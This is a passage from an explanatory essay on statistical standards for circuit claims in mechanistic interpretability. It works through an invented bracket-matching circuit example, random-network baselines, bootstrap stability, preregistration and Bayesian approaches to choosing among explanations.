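Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Only two clearly distinguished a good score from proof that the mechanism was the cause, and both were papers about flaws in existing methods. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, so the counts are weak evidence about the whole field. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not normally include one.

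### A circuit claim from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a language model uses a 40-edge circuit to choose between a closing parenthesis and a closing square bracket in code.

Before the search, the researcher specifies the task, giving half the weight to ordinary prompts and half to interventions on groups of edges. A circuit may have up to 60 edges, and edges outside it take their values from a prompt with the other opening bracket. The error is the share of queries on which the circuit and the network score different brackets highest, and the researcher will accept an error of up to 10%.

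**Testing the circuit.** The search uses 500 prompts and the test uses 500 new ones. The circuit has an error of 4% on ordinary prompts and 20% on interventions, so

L = 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%,

which is over the limit. With only ordinary prompts, the researcher would have reported 96% agreement and stopped there.

**Comparing with random networks.** The researcher repeats the search on 99 randomized networks. A random network might score the same bracket higher on every prompt, and even an empty circuit could match that. The researcher therefore measures the difference between the two brackets' scores on each prompt and correlates the circuit's differences with the network's. The correlation is 0.93 for the trained network and at most 0.71 for the random ones, so p = 1/100 = 0.01.

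**Measuring uncertainty.** Of the 40 edges, 25 appear in at least 95 of 100 bootstrap circuits. The other 15 come and go.

To check whether a different circuit does equally well, the researcher runs a second search that penalizes overlap with the first circuit. It finds a 38-edge circuit that also has an error of 4% on ordinary prompts. This circuit shares the 25 stable edges and adds 13 new ones. Changing those 13 edges in the full network changes the preferred bracket on 30% of prompts, so the first circuit is incomplete. The researcher then combines the two circuits into one with 53 edges, which has an error of 3% on ordinary prompts and 7% on interventions, or 5% overall.

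The researcher thought of combining the circuits only after seeing the results, so the combined circuit has to pass the tests again on new prompts and interventions. The researcher must also run both searches on the random networks, or the comparison would favor the trained network.

If the results hold up, the researcher can report that a 53-edge circuit predicts the network's choice of bracket, and the effects of the tested interventions, with an error of about 5%. The researcher should also state which ablation was used, what kind of code the prompts contained, and which 25 edges are stable.

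Researchers should not call the circuit the smallest possible. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) explains that one example is enough to show that some circuit of at most 53 edges is sufficient, but showing that no smaller circuit is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller circuit. The 53 edges alone have about nine quadrillion subsets.

### Cost and exemptions

The invented study needs two searches on each of 100 networks, or 200 searches instead of one. On one machine, this takes about 17 hours at five minutes per search, but more than six months at a day per search. The bootstrap adds little computing time if the researcher has stored each edge's score for each prompt. In a big network, interventions can take more computing time than the searches. Méloux and colleagues warn that a wide range of queries could require a prohibitive amount of data, while a narrow range may leave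 ties.

A researcher who lacks the resources for every step can still report which ones are missing. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for community guidelines based on this principle. Researchers would describe each circuit claim in a shared machine-readable format, including its nodes, edges, interventions and results, so that others could recompute the scores. If a technical obstacle prevented a check, researchers would estimate the remaining uncertainty.

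Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, where researchers are looking for hypotheses and a false lead does little harm. They also regard ordinary performance benchmarks as well-posed, because the question of how well a model does on a given task has one answer. The exemption for exploration is sensible as long as papers clearly label exploratory findings, since many of the examples that later proved misleading began as exploration and then circulated as results.

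### Registering claims in advance

That label is easier to trust when researchers preregister their studies, which means publishing their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the results. Readers can then tell which findings came from analyses added later. Psychologists adopted preregistration after many of their findings failed to replicate. Méloux and colleagues suggest it for interpretability, along with shared activation data and meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies.

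*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), from a neighboring field, argues that inexpensive experiments make selective reporting worse, because a researcher can try hundreds of variants and publish the best one. This answers a version of the common objection that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment takes a few seconds and costs a dollar. The paper's template therefore includes a question about how many variants the researchers tried beforehand. The same reasoning applies to circuit searches and to claims that a circuit is stable. *Explanation Multiplicity* points out that a researcher with enough freedom over the analysis can manufacture stability too.

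*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes an interpretability project in which researchers set numerical pass marks before the analysis. According to the paper, three of the project's most useful results came from clear failures to meet them. One was that, near the end of training, estimates from attribution patching, the gradient approximation used in EAP, correlated negatively with the measured effects of interventions. With looser standards, a researcher might have explained this away.

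*Same behavior, different mechanism* adds that a small pilot study can predict how much data a claim will need. A researcher could then register the claim and the amount of data planned to test it, as in a clinical trial.

### Bayesian explanations

Méloux and colleagues also propose a Bayesian version of interpretability. The researcher starts with a prior probability for each explanation, perhaps favoring sparse ones, and updates it with the evidence:

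P(e | data) ∝ P(data | e) × P(e).

The result is a probability for each explanation, known as the posterior. Suppose that two circuits start at 50% each and that the researcher changes an edge found only in the first. The network's answer has an 80% chance of changing if the first circuit is the correct explanation, and a 10% chance if the second is. If the answer changes, the odds become 8 to 1 in favor of the first circuit, and its probability rises to about 89%. Méloux and colleagues suggest choosing the interventions that should reduce the uncertainty most.

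When explanations tie, the posterior stays spread out only if the prior was spread out. Tied circuits give the data the same probability, so the data never change their relative odds. A researcher who starts with 90% on one circuit and 10% on the other, because an earlier paper favored the first, will still have those probabilities after a million prompts. The posterior then looks like a finding although it only repeats the prior. Researchers who report a posterior over explanations should publish the prior next to it and try several priors.

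*CIRCUS* (2026) takes a similar but simpler approach that doesn't require a prior. It runs a circuit search with many combinations of thresholds and scores each edge by the share of circuits that contain it. It sorts the edges into core, contingent and noise, and leaves the unstable ones out of the report. In an intervention test, the selected edges mattered significantly more than matched controls.

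The paper's scores only loosely resemble the Bayesian probabilities it compares them to. Adding strict thresholds to the list would lower the scores of many edges without any new evidence about the network. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems in that field, suggests that statisticians could find circuits by adapting Bayesian methods for learning graph structure. It also proposes a measure, similar to R² in regression, of how much of a network's behavior a circuit accounts for.
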